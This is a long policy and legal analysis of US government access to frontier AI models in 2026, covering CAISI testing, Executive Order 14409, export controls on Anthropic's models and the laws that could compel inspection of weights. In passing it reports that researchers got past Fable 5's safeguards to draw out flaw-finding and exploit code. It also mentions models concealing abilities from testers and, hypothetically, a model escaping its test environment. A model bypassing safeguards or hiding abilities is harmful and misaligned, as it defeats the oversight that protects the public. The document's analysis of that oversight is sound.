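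The agreements let officials test models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers often provide versions with weakened safeguards or none, so CAISI can learn more than a customer could. Staff from other agencies may join in, and testing can take place in classified environments. NIST did not explain in the announcement how long officials may keep using a model or what they may do with the transcripts.

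The public has since learned less about this work. Within a week, the Commerce Department removed details of the new agreements from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Senator Ted Budd objected in a letter to two White House officials (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He welcomed the NSA's expertise but argued that outside researchers and businesses benefit from CAISI's reports, which had exposed security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

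CAISI is the industry's main government contact for testing. It answers to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department controls exports. A developer that shows CAISI a weakness in its model is therefore showing the weakness to the department that can restrict who uses the model.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public reporting and did not cover other frontier developers. Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026) reports that Meta was still outside the programme in late June, when the White House was urging it to submit its models.

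### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. The main reason was Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software faster than anyone could fix them. Anthropic had not released the model to the public that spring but had shared a preview with about 150 organisations working on cyber defence, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

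Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), covers access to models. Section 3(a) gave officials from the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (which protects civilian government networks) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials, all of them in the executive branch.

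The wording leaves some doubt about whether the director sets the threshold, applies it to each model, or both. The Defense One article *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* interprets it to mean that the director decides which models meet the threshold. Officials share the assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might never learn how its model scored.

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out that only part of this scheme is voluntary. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," he wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense. The NSA can test a released model much as any customer would, even if the developer declines the program. The label imposes no legal duty, but it is an official finding that a model is unusually good at hacking, and another department could cite it when deciding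 whether to restrict the model.

Section 3(b) describes a voluntary framework through which a developer can ask whether a model still in development would count as covered, give the government access to it, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" who get it early. The government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to those partners. Press reports often shorten this to 30 days before public release, but the public waits longer than that if the partners first get a few weeks of their own.

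An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump refused to sign it in May, saying that he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. His adviser David Sacks called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because developers could now take part without delaying their releases. But the shorter period gives the government's testers less time to find abilities that a model conceals.

The order's only protection for developers is a phrase that makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The requirement on use may matter most, since it could stop an agency that has tested a model for 30 days from keeping it for its own operations. But the order contains no such rule and leaves the details to the framework. Unlike the minimisation rules for surveillance, which the FISA court has to approve, the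 equivalent rules for AI models do not need any court's approval.

The order gives developers no way to enforce even a good rule in court. Under Section 5(c), a standard clause in executive orders, it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A company whose secrets leaked would need some other basis for a lawsuit, such as a signed contract.

Under section 3(c), nothing "in this section" should be read as authorising a mandatory licence or approval for new models. The clause is narrower than the explicit ban on mandatory licensing that Defense One described, because it does not stop an agency from using a power it already has under another law. Section 5(a) preserves those powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

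### The framework nobody outside can read

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The White House decided not to publish the framework, and an official explained to Axios that officials would not "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

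The next day, officials went over the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Forlini (2026) in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Some smaller companies also attended. Firms the White House had not invited could not find out what the framework contained, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers.

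One rule did become public. The White House told the companies that the programme would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Officials can examine the weights of these models without permission once they are released. But a dangerous model cannot be recalled by then, so the exclusion removes early testing for the models where a mistake would be hardest to correct.

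Some secrecy is easy to justify. If the benchmark's questions were public, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and foreign governments could see which hacking skills the US government worried about. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that review before release is reasonable and that some technical details should stay classified. But she points out that export rules have for decades included public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. Companies could therefore tell whether the rules applied to them. De Mooy also wants a written explanation for each decision, a right of appeal, and automatic permission to release the model if the government misses its deadline.

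### The NSA as tester and customer

The NSA wants access to more than the models that developers choose to submit. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August 2026, "We want access to all the models." He said the agency was talking to frontier developers, but did not name them or say whether any had provided an unreleased model, Defense One reported.

Kosiba was talking about using models as well as testing them. Three days after the June order, Trump signed a separate memorandum on AI for national security, which directed the military and the intelligence agencies, which include the NSA, to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. Defense One cites New York Times reporting that the NSA was already using versions of Mythos experimentally, to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese,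 Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

This gives the agency two interests in the same test. A model that scores high on the benchmark would endanger the public if criminals got it, and would also be valuable to an agency that spies on foreign networks. There is good reason to involve the NSA, because judging a hacking model well probably requires its hackers. But an agency that also wants to use the model has a motive to keep using it after the test ends. Kosiba said that people would always check that the NSA's use of AI complied with the law. Those checks are internal, and the NSA's internal checks took years to stop its analysts' improper searches of Section 702 data.

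Access has also been uneven within the government. According to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), CAISI and the NSA, the country's main electronic spying agency, had the preview of Mythos in April 2026, but CISA, the agency responsible for protecting civilian networks, did not.

### Does any of this reach the weights?

The public record does not show whether any arrangement gives the government the weights of a closed frontier model or only use of the model. The June order refers to "access" without defining it. Defense One notes that the word could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a version inside a government environment, or receiving access for security testing.

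The available evidence mostly suggests that the government uses frontier models without holding their weights. NIST describes models with reduced safeguards, which a developer can provide through an interface to its own servers. After the June dispute with the Commerce Department, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, and computing power for their research, but did not mention weights. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 during that dispute, which suggests that the model ran on systems that Anthropic could switch off.

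Testing in classified environments is the most likely exception. For a model to run on a sealed government network, like OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos, its weights must be on that network, though they may be encrypted. Nobody has said publicly how weights are handled in CAISI's classified tests, or whether a developer removes the model afterwards.

Even without weights, testers may learn a lot about how a company builds its models. The Congressional Research Service expects participating companies may face more probing questions about their models' design and training data. It also warns that collecting these details in federal systems could attract attackers.

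### Nineteen days in June

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group working on cyber defence. The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic gave the government a preview before the release. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Their report reached the government.

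On June 12 Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world could use either model. The requirement included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

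In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputed the danger, reporting that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. It nevertheless trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), on June 26 Lutnick allowed access to Mythos 5 for an approved list of organisations, noting that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after it had gone offline.

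A bypass that gave any Fable user the full hacking abilities of Mythos would have been serious, and officials could not safely wait weeks to find out whether this one did. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found a factual basis in the public record for the claim that foreign military intelligence services might exploit the models, but the law firm was much less sure of the legal basis for the controls. Lutnick relied on a power to control emerging technologies and on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet he applied the licence requirement to every foreigner, including Canadians. He also treated remote use of a model as an export, although the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was generally not an export if no technology or source code changed hands.

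Such letters are a normal export control tool. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has often sent them to chip companies and does not publish them. Nobody had used one so broadly against an AI model before. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

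Anthropic never challenged the letter in court. HSF Kramer concluded that cooperation might get companies faster results than a lawsuit, which is probably right for a company losing sales every day. But when companies cooperate instead of suing, judges seldom get to decide whether the government was entitled to act. One of Anthropic's customers, Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued. The department lifted the controls days later, so the government could argue that there was nothing left to decide.

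### GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still under control, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and began a limited release on June 26. About 20 partners were to have access, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", as Quartz (2026) reported.

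OpenAI objected publicly in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, writing that a process like this should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them. Altman later described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). In early July the administration gave what Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called a "green light", and OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9.

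No order or licence requirement forced OpenAI to wait. It may have thought the request sensible, since it was worried about misuse too and had spent weeks strengthening the model's safeguards. But the government had also just shut down its main competitor's newest products with a letter, which would have made a request from the White House harder to refuse.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

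Since February, Anthropic had also been in a dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted to use the company's models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow two uses, fully automated killing and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, a label that marks a supplier as a danger to military systems. Just Security dates the label to February, while Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* puts it in March. Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also announced that the government would phase out Anthropic's tools over six months.

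Anthropic sued, and a federal judge called the label "Orwellian" and temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. Two lawsuits were pending in May, and the dispute was still unresolved in August, when Kosiba spoke. By then the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had negotiated exceptions with Anthropic and was using the company's most powerful model.

The Pentagon has a reasonable case. Elected officials and the officers under them are supposed to decide how the country fights, and a general who relies on a system in wartime needs to know that its maker will not withdraw it over a policy disagreement. But government lawyers often decide in secret what the law allows, as they did with telephone records under Section 215, so a company that agrees to all lawful uses is agreeing to interpretations it may never see.

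The dispute also shows why it matters who holds the weights. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can set limits and end the service if the customer breaks them. If the Pentagon had its own usable copy, the same limits would be only contractual promises, and Anthropic would have to learn of a violation before it could object. Other developers have an incentive to avoid a similar dispute. OpenAI signed a contract for AI services on classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

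### Licensing without a law

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the June events and the secret framework together amount to a licensing system that Congress never passed. The executive sets the standard, chooses who gets early access and decides when the public may have the model. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, makes the same charge and adds that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements for approval. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objects that outsiders cannot learn the criteria for evaluating models or who the trusted partners are.

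The charge fits June well, because two of the three leading American developers then had products they could not offer freely until an official agreed. It is harder to tell whether the charge fits the system that followed, because the framework is secret and the government had no finished procedure in June. Officials may since have settled on a routine that rarely delays anyone. Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it in July, according to Forlini, with no reported dispute.

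Even a routine that works smoothly would leave room for favouritism. De Mooy estimated in August that about 100 organisations had early access under unpublished criteria. A bank or hospital with early access could start fixing its software weeks before one without it. The Center for American Progress imagines a President giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and withholding it from the other. It has no evidence that this has happened, and it accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. But the Church Committee's findings are a reason to take the possibility seriously, and under the present arrangements outsiders would be unlikely to notice such favouritism.

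### Who outside the executive approves access?

Apart from the developer, nobody outside the executive branch reviews the government's decisions about access to frontier models before they take effect. CAISI tests models under agreements that it negotiates itself. The NSA's director decides which models count as covered after consulting other officials, and Lutnick acted against Anthropic without even a review by other agencies. Judges have become involved only afterwards, when Anthropic and Legion sued. Members of Congress have mostly written letters. One letter to Lutnick, which the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026) published six days after the export controls began, said that he appeared to be making a significant new use of his powers.

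The developer's consent means more than the telegraph companies' consent did in SHAMROCK, because an AI company can usually see how officials use a model on its own servers. But a frontier developer wants to sell to the government, launch its models on time and serve customers abroad, and in 2026 the administration showed that it could interfere with all three. The developer may therefore agree to an inspection that it would have contested before a judge.

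## What law could compel a developer to open its weights?

Officials would need a statute to examine a developer's weights if the developer refused. In 1952, the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills during the Korean War, holding that a President can't take private property just because he thinks national security requires it. The executive order of June 2026 doesn't give officials the authority they would need, because it invokes no statute. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* predicts that courts would immediately stop a mandatory approval process that no statute authorized.

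Congress has not written a law for inspecting model weights, so government lawyers would have to apply an older one beyond its original purpose. FISA almost never applies to a domestic developer's weights. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for directing industry, comes closer to covering them.

### FISA's powers

An order for electronic surveillance fits badly, because it is mainly for intercepting communications and a stored file of weights is not a communication. An order for a physical search looks more promising. FISA defines a physical search as an intrusion into premises or property that is meant to result in the "seizure, reproduction, inspection, or alteration" of information or property, and copying weights matches that definition almost exactly.

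However, both kinds of order require probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. FISA treats a company incorporated in the United States as an American, and neither building a dangerous model nor having foreign investors or customers makes the company a foreign agent.

The answer changes if a foreign government secretly directs the company, or if an employee is stealing weights for one. In the second case, the FBI could get an order to search the employee's home and laptop, and could copy any weights it found there. It might also argue that the order should cover the developer's servers, because the employee uses them. But the search would target the spy and would not give officials a general right to test the model.

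Before March 2020, the government's best chance of obtaining weights under FISA was the business-records power in Section 215. It let the FBI demand "any tangible things" relevant to an investigation of terrorism or spying, or to one seeking foreign intelligence that did not concern an American. Judges had read that wording to cover nearly every American's telephone records, so they might well have read it to cover a file of weights. If the FBI suspected that foreign hackers had tampered with a model, the model would have been obvious evidence. Demanding weights for a routine safety test would have been harder to justify, because finding out whether an American product is dangerous is not an investigation of foreign spying.

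When Section 215 lapsed, the law went back to its 1998 version, which covers only the records of common carriers such as airlines, public accommodations such as hotels, physical storage facilities and vehicle rental firms. The FBI must also have specific facts suggesting that the records are about a foreign power or its agent. A frontier developer is none of these businesses. A lawyer could argue that a data centre is a physical storage facility, but the weights inside it would still not be records about a foreign agent. The broader Section 215 still applies only to investigations and offences that began before the lapse, so it is nearly useless for new models.

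Section 702 raises a different problem, because a frontier developer probably does have to obey its directives. The 2024 definition covers any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications or may do so, with exceptions such as homes and restaurants. A company that runs a chatbot stores its customers' conversations, so it may have qualified even under the older wording. A directive can demand "all information, facilities, or assistance" necessary for the surveillance, and a company that disobeys a valid one faces fines of at least $250,000 a day, according to the Brennan Center.

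But the assistance must serve to collect the communications of a foreigner abroad. Officials could demand a foreign target's chats with the model, and the developer could hand those over without the weights. An ambitious government lawyer might argue that analysts need the model itself to reconstruct answers the developer had deleted. That argument is not certain to fail, given what the court accepted as "relevant" in 2006, especially if the judge heard only the government. The developer could challenge the directive before the FISA court, a right that the Congressional Research Service says providers keep despite the June lapse. Existing approvals expire in March 2027.

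### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act gives the President two powers that might apply to a model. Title I lets him direct what companies supply, and section 705, in Title VII, lets him collect information about them.

In February 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic that it might invoke the act to use the company's software even without its agreement, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argued that the threat probably rested on Title I and that its legality depended on what the Pentagon demanded. The government can clearly require a company to fill its orders first for a product the company already sells. It is less clear whether the government can demand that product without the company's usual restrictions, though Title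 I lets the President allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary, which favours the government. An order to retrain the model without its safeguards would be the hardest to defend, because the retrained model would look like a new product.

A demand for a copy of the weights falls between the last two. The file already exists, so the developer would have nothing to build. But under the act's regulations, a company may normally refuse an order for an item it doesn't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Frontier developers mostly sell the use of their models and keep the weights, so the developer probably has the better argument. That argument would be weaker for a company that already installs its models on classified government networks, as OpenAI did at Los Alamos, because it already supplies something close to what the government wants.

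Title I also contains a scarcity test. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the President must find that a material is "scarce and critical" and that the country cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without serious disruption to the civilian market. This test suits software less well than a physical material such as aluminium, because a developer can copy its weights at almost no cost. But the statute applies the test to controls on a material's general distribution, so it might not protect a developer from an order for a single copy.

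Section 705 is a more natural basis for an inspection. It lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" and covers inspections of a company's records, premises and property. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI apparently relied on it. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo from the Institute for Law and AI written while the order was in force, explains that developers had to report on their training runs, their safety test results, who owned and held the weights, and how the weights were protected. They did not have to hand over the weights. President Trump revoked the order in 2025.

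Lawyers disagree about how much further section 705 could go. LawAI thought the main public objections to Biden's order were legally dubious, but noted that the Commerce Department had mostly used the power for one-off surveys of defence industries. Ball and Frazier (2026) were more sceptical. In *Kicking the Tires*, they argued that Title VII is meant to help officials administer the act and find weak points in supply chains, and that compelled disclosure of a model "does not fit neatly" into any of the act's powers.

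Their argument is strongest against the proposal they were discussing, which would require government vetting of every frontier model, because a general safety review before public release would have little to do with defence supplies. The argument is weaker if the military depends on one model and officials suspect that somebody has tampered with it. Checking that model would resemble inspecting a munitions factory, and section 705 might well allow it.

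It would also run into the major questions doctrine, under which courts want clear permission from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court recently used the doctrine against the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that a system of government approval for AI models would need new legislation for this reason.

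A developer that received a section 705 subpoena could refuse and make the government ask a federal court to enforce it, but wilful refusal is a crime. Rozenshtein expects that a company given a formal order under the act would comply under protest and ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which can come within days. That might be too late if the company had already handed over its weights, because a judge could not easily verify that officials had deleted their copy. The threat of an order may also be enough to make a company agree, in which case no judge would rule on the government's power.

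The act may lapse. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding law that the President signed in early September, moved the act's expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026. A House bill would renew the act for five years but limit Title I to declared emergencies.

### Subpoenas and trade controls

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can require companies to answer questions for an industry study even if it does not suspect them of wrongdoing. LawAI considers this useful for tracking AI development, but such a study produces written reports. To get the model itself, the commission would do better to open an investigation. If it suspected that a developer had falsely advertised its model as unable to help hackers, the weights would be relevant evidence, and the commission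 could seek them through a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that covers physical items as well as documents.

Courts readily enforce such demands. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court required only that the agency have authority to investigate, that its demand be reasonably definite and that the information be reasonably relevant. It added that an agency could act out of nothing more than "official curiosity". But the developer can contest the demand before it has to comply, and a judge could decide that a supervised test on the developer's own machines would answer the commission's question.

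Other laws give the government leverage over developers more than access to their weights. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President, after declaring an emergency, "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions involving foreigners. LawAI points out that the act exempts "informational materials", which might include weights, and Ball and Frazier doubt that courts would let the government use it to vet American companies' models. Export controls can stop a developer from serving foreign customers, as they did in June 2026. They don't entitle officials to access the model, but officials can offer to lift the controls in exchange for access.

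### What the Fourth Amendment requires

Even a clear statute would have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which protects businesses as well as homes. A criminal search warrant requires probable cause to believe that the search will uncover evidence of a crime. Officials who inspect restaurants or factories rarely have probable cause, so courts have developed separate rules for administrative searches, which check compliance with regulations.

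The modern rules began with Roland Camara, who refused in 1963 to let San Francisco housing inspectors into his home without a warrant. The city prosecuted him. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court held that the inspectors needed a warrant, but made such warrants easier to get. The inspectors only had to show that his building met reasonable standards for choosing which buildings to inspect, such as age or the time since the last inspection, even if they did not suspect him of anything. A companion case extended the rule to commercial property.

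Eleven years later, in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Court applied it to workplace safety inspections. An inspector had asked to see the working areas of Barlow's, a plumbing and electrical firm in Idaho. The owner learned that nobody had complained and that the firm had come up in the agency's selection process, and he refused to let the inspector in. The Court ruled for him, objecting that warrantless inspections gave officials in the field "almost unbridled discretion" over whom to search and when. The agency could still get a warrant by showing that it had chosen the firm under a general plan based on neutral criteria.

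For AI, a judge would therefore ask why officials had chosen one developer over another. An inspection of every model above a fixed level of computing power would pass easily. Officials who skipped three similar models to inspect a fourth would have trouble pointing to a neutral plan.

"Closely regulated" industries are the main exception. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Court upheld a warrantless inspection in which police found stolen vehicles at a Brooklyn junkyard that dismantled cars for parts. The Court set three conditions for inspecting a closely regulated business without a warrant. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, and warrantless inspections must be necessary to serve that interest. The law must also substitute for a warrant by telling owners to expect inspections and by limiting when, where and how far inspectors may search.

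The Court read the exception narrowly in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, and a hotelier who refused could be jailed for up to six months. The Court struck down the rule because hoteliers had no chance to contest a demand before facing punishment, a safeguard called precompliance review. It noted that it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. It declined to add hotels because nothing inherent in running one posed "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare".

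### Is frontier AI closely regulated?

Under present law, a court would probably not treat frontier AI development as a closely regulated industry. The exception for such industries assumes that a business owner knows the government will be watching closely, but federal law does not license frontier developers or set general safety standards for their models, and the June order disclaims any mandatory licensing. A model that can find thousands of software flaws poses a more obvious public risk than a hotel does, but danger alone isn't enough for the exception to apply.

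Congress could change that fairly quickly. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), which upheld warrantless inspections of mines, the Court rejected the idea that only industries with a long history of regulation could qualify for the exception. It reasoned that inspectors could otherwise never enter new industries such as nuclear power without a warrant. In 1972 it had also upheld warrantless inspections of gun dealers, only four years after Congress passed the main federal gun law. A detailed licensing law for frontier models might therefore bring AI within the exception. Congress would still have to explain why officials could not get a warrant first, which would be hard if they had scheduled the inspections weeks ahead.

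Without the exception, officials would need a warrant or would have to offer the developer precompliance review. The review can be simple. Under *Patel*, a hearing is necessary only if the business objects, and it can be held by an administrative law judge, who works within an agency but rules independently. Police who fear that somebody will alter the records can guard them until the hearing.

An AI developer could receive a written demand naming the model, the depth of access and the reason, with perhaps a week to object. To guard against tampering, officials could have the developer record a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and inspectors would later check that the hash still matched. If a model had broken out of its test environment and was attacking other companies, officials could rely on the Fourth Amendment's exception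 for emergencies.

However, the Constitution does not guarantee the developer a hearing in every case. An inspector with a warrant has already satisfied a neutral judge, and *Barlow's* accepted that the judge could issue the warrant ex parte. If Congress wanted developers to be heard before every contested inspection, it would have to write that into the law.

### The chemical weapons warrant

The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 already applies these principles to inspections of sensitive private technology. Congress passed it to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997 that lets international inspectors visit chemical plants to check that nobody is making weapons. LawAI considers only whether the act's ban on helping to make chemical weapons could stop the release of a dangerous model. The act's inspection rules are a more useful example,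 although they don't apply to AI developers.

Officials must first ask the plant's owner for consent, which the owner may refuse for any reason or none. If the owner refuses, they must go to a magistrate judge, a federal judge who handles warrants and other preliminary matters. What they must prove depends on the type of inspection.

Officials need an administrative warrant for a routine inspection. A sworn statement must show, among other things, that the treaty covers the plant, what the inspectors want to examine, and how the plant was selected. No evidence of wrongdoing is necessary. A challenge inspection, which takes place because another country suspects a violation of the treaty, requires a criminal search warrant, with probable cause and a specific description of the place and the things officials may seize.

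An administrative warrant to inspect a plant is closer to an AI inspection than a wiretap order is. The plant's owner knows about the inspection and does not have to be a foreign agent, and inspectors can return without accusing anyone. An AI version could let officials inspect every model above a published threshold under an administrative warrant, but require probable cause before they searched a particular developer's models for a hidden ability. A magistrate could check an application for the administrative warrant only if the threshold were public or the magistrate could see it. The NSA's classified benchmark would make that check difficult.

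The chemical law also bars inspectors from examining a company's financial, pricing, personnel or research data unless the treaty requires it. The Senate approved the treaty on the condition that samples collected in the United States not go to foreign laboratories. An AI law could similarly keep weights on the developer's premises, but it could hardly exclude research data. A chemical inspector can test for nerve agent without learning a company's trade secrets, but an AI inspector would need to study the weights, which are the developer's most valuable secret.

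The procedure shares a weakness with the FISA court, because hearings on the warrant are ex parte unless the government asks otherwise. Since the owner has already refused consent and knows that the inspectors are coming, there is little reason to exclude its lawyers, especially from a routine case. A version for AI should drop this rule.

### Would the government have to pay?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency secret test data to get approval for its pesticides. From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed that such data would stay confidential, so using or disclosing it in violation of that guarantee could be a taking. From 1978 the law gave companies notice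 of how the agency might use their data. The Court held that a company that submitted data after that, in return for permission to sell a pesticide, could not claim a taking when the agency used the data as the law allowed.

A developer that shared its weights under a written promise of confidentiality would resemble Monsanto before 1978. If Congress made access to the weights a condition of releasing a model, the government would cite the Court's ruling on the later period. The developer would answer with *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). In that case, the government had fined raisin growers who refused to hand over part of their crop, arguing that this was a condition of selling the rest. The Court threw out the fine because the demand was a taking. Chief Justice Roberts distinguished *Monsanto* on the ground that raisins "are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack",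 but a model that can write cyberattacks is closer to a pesticide.

Whether the government must pay also depends on how it inspects the weights. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken property by forcing farms to admit union organisers, but said that its ruling did not threaten ordinary health and safety inspections. Studying weights on the developer's premises would therefore probably require no payment. Keeping a copy would be more likely to count as a taking, and using that copy for the NSA's own operations would look much more like taking a product without paying for it.

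Even a developer that proved a taking might receive little compensation, which depends on the owner's loss, not the government's gain. In *Brown v. Legal Foundation of Washington* (2003), the Supreme Court held that the government owed nothing for taking interest that the owners could not have earned for themselves. A developer keeps its own weights after officials copy them, so if the copy stays secret and unused, it may lose almost nothing. If an agency used the copy instead of buying the service, the developer would lose roughly the fee the agency should have paid.

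A leak would cost the developer far more than the inspection itself, and compensation might be harder to recover. A taking generally has to be an intended or predictable result of government action, and officials would argue that a theft by foreign hackers was neither. A claim for compensation would not normally stop the inspection, because courts rarely block a taking if the owner can sue for payment afterwards. The chemical weapons act addresses part of this problem by letting companies sue the United States for harm caused by inspectors, including foreign inspectors whom the government does not employ.

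## Where does the comparison with wiretap orders fail?

Congress designed the FISA court around wiretaps. A wiretap is meant to capture what someone says and works only if that person doesn't know about it, whereas officials inspect a model to find out what the software can do, usually with help from the company that made it. Several rules that suit wiretaps make little sense for model inspections, although some of the differences are smaller than they first look.

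### The developer normally has to know

Courts hear wiretap applications ex parte mainly to keep the target unaware, but a developer warned of an inspection can do much less to frustrate it than a wiretap target could. The weights stay on the developer's servers and the model keeps its abilities whether or not the company knows that inspectors are coming. Inspectors also need help from the company's engineers, who know which file is in use, what software runs it and how to turn off the model's safeguards.

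Officials could sometimes get the weights without the developer's knowledge. AI companies often run their models in data centres owned by other companies, and officials could order the owner to copy the weights and keep quiet. Encryption might prevent this, and the copy would be harder to use without the developer's software. But the owner would have less reason to resist than the developer, because it would be giving up another company's secrets, much as the telegraph companies gave up their customers' messages in SHAMROCK. A developer can be sure of learning about an inspection only if the law requires officials to tell it.

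### How Yahoo fought a secret order

Yahoo's challenge of 2007 and 2008 is the best public record of what a company can do once it knows about a secret order. The government had directed Yahoo to help it monitor certain customers abroad under the Protect America Act, a temporary law that Section 702 later replaced. Yahoo refused, and in November 2007 the government asked the FISA court to compel it. Yahoo's lawyers argued in writing that the directives violated the statute, the Fourth Amendment and the separation of powers, and they appealed when they lost.

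Both sides attended the closed hearing on the appeal, and each had 45 minutes to argue, according to a transcript from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review (2008). Marc Zwillinger, representing Yahoo, asked to save 15 of his minutes for a reply, and the presiding judge allowed him five.

Yahoo lost the appeal, but both courts rejected the government's argument that the company could not rely on its customers' Fourth Amendment rights. In *In re Directives* (2008), the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review reasoned that Congress had let providers challenge a directive's legality without limiting the grounds. Zwillinger's law firm, ZwillGen, later explained in *Highlights from the Newly Declassified FISCR Documents* (2014) that if the government had won this point, nobody could have challenged such surveillance until prosecutors used the results against a defendant.

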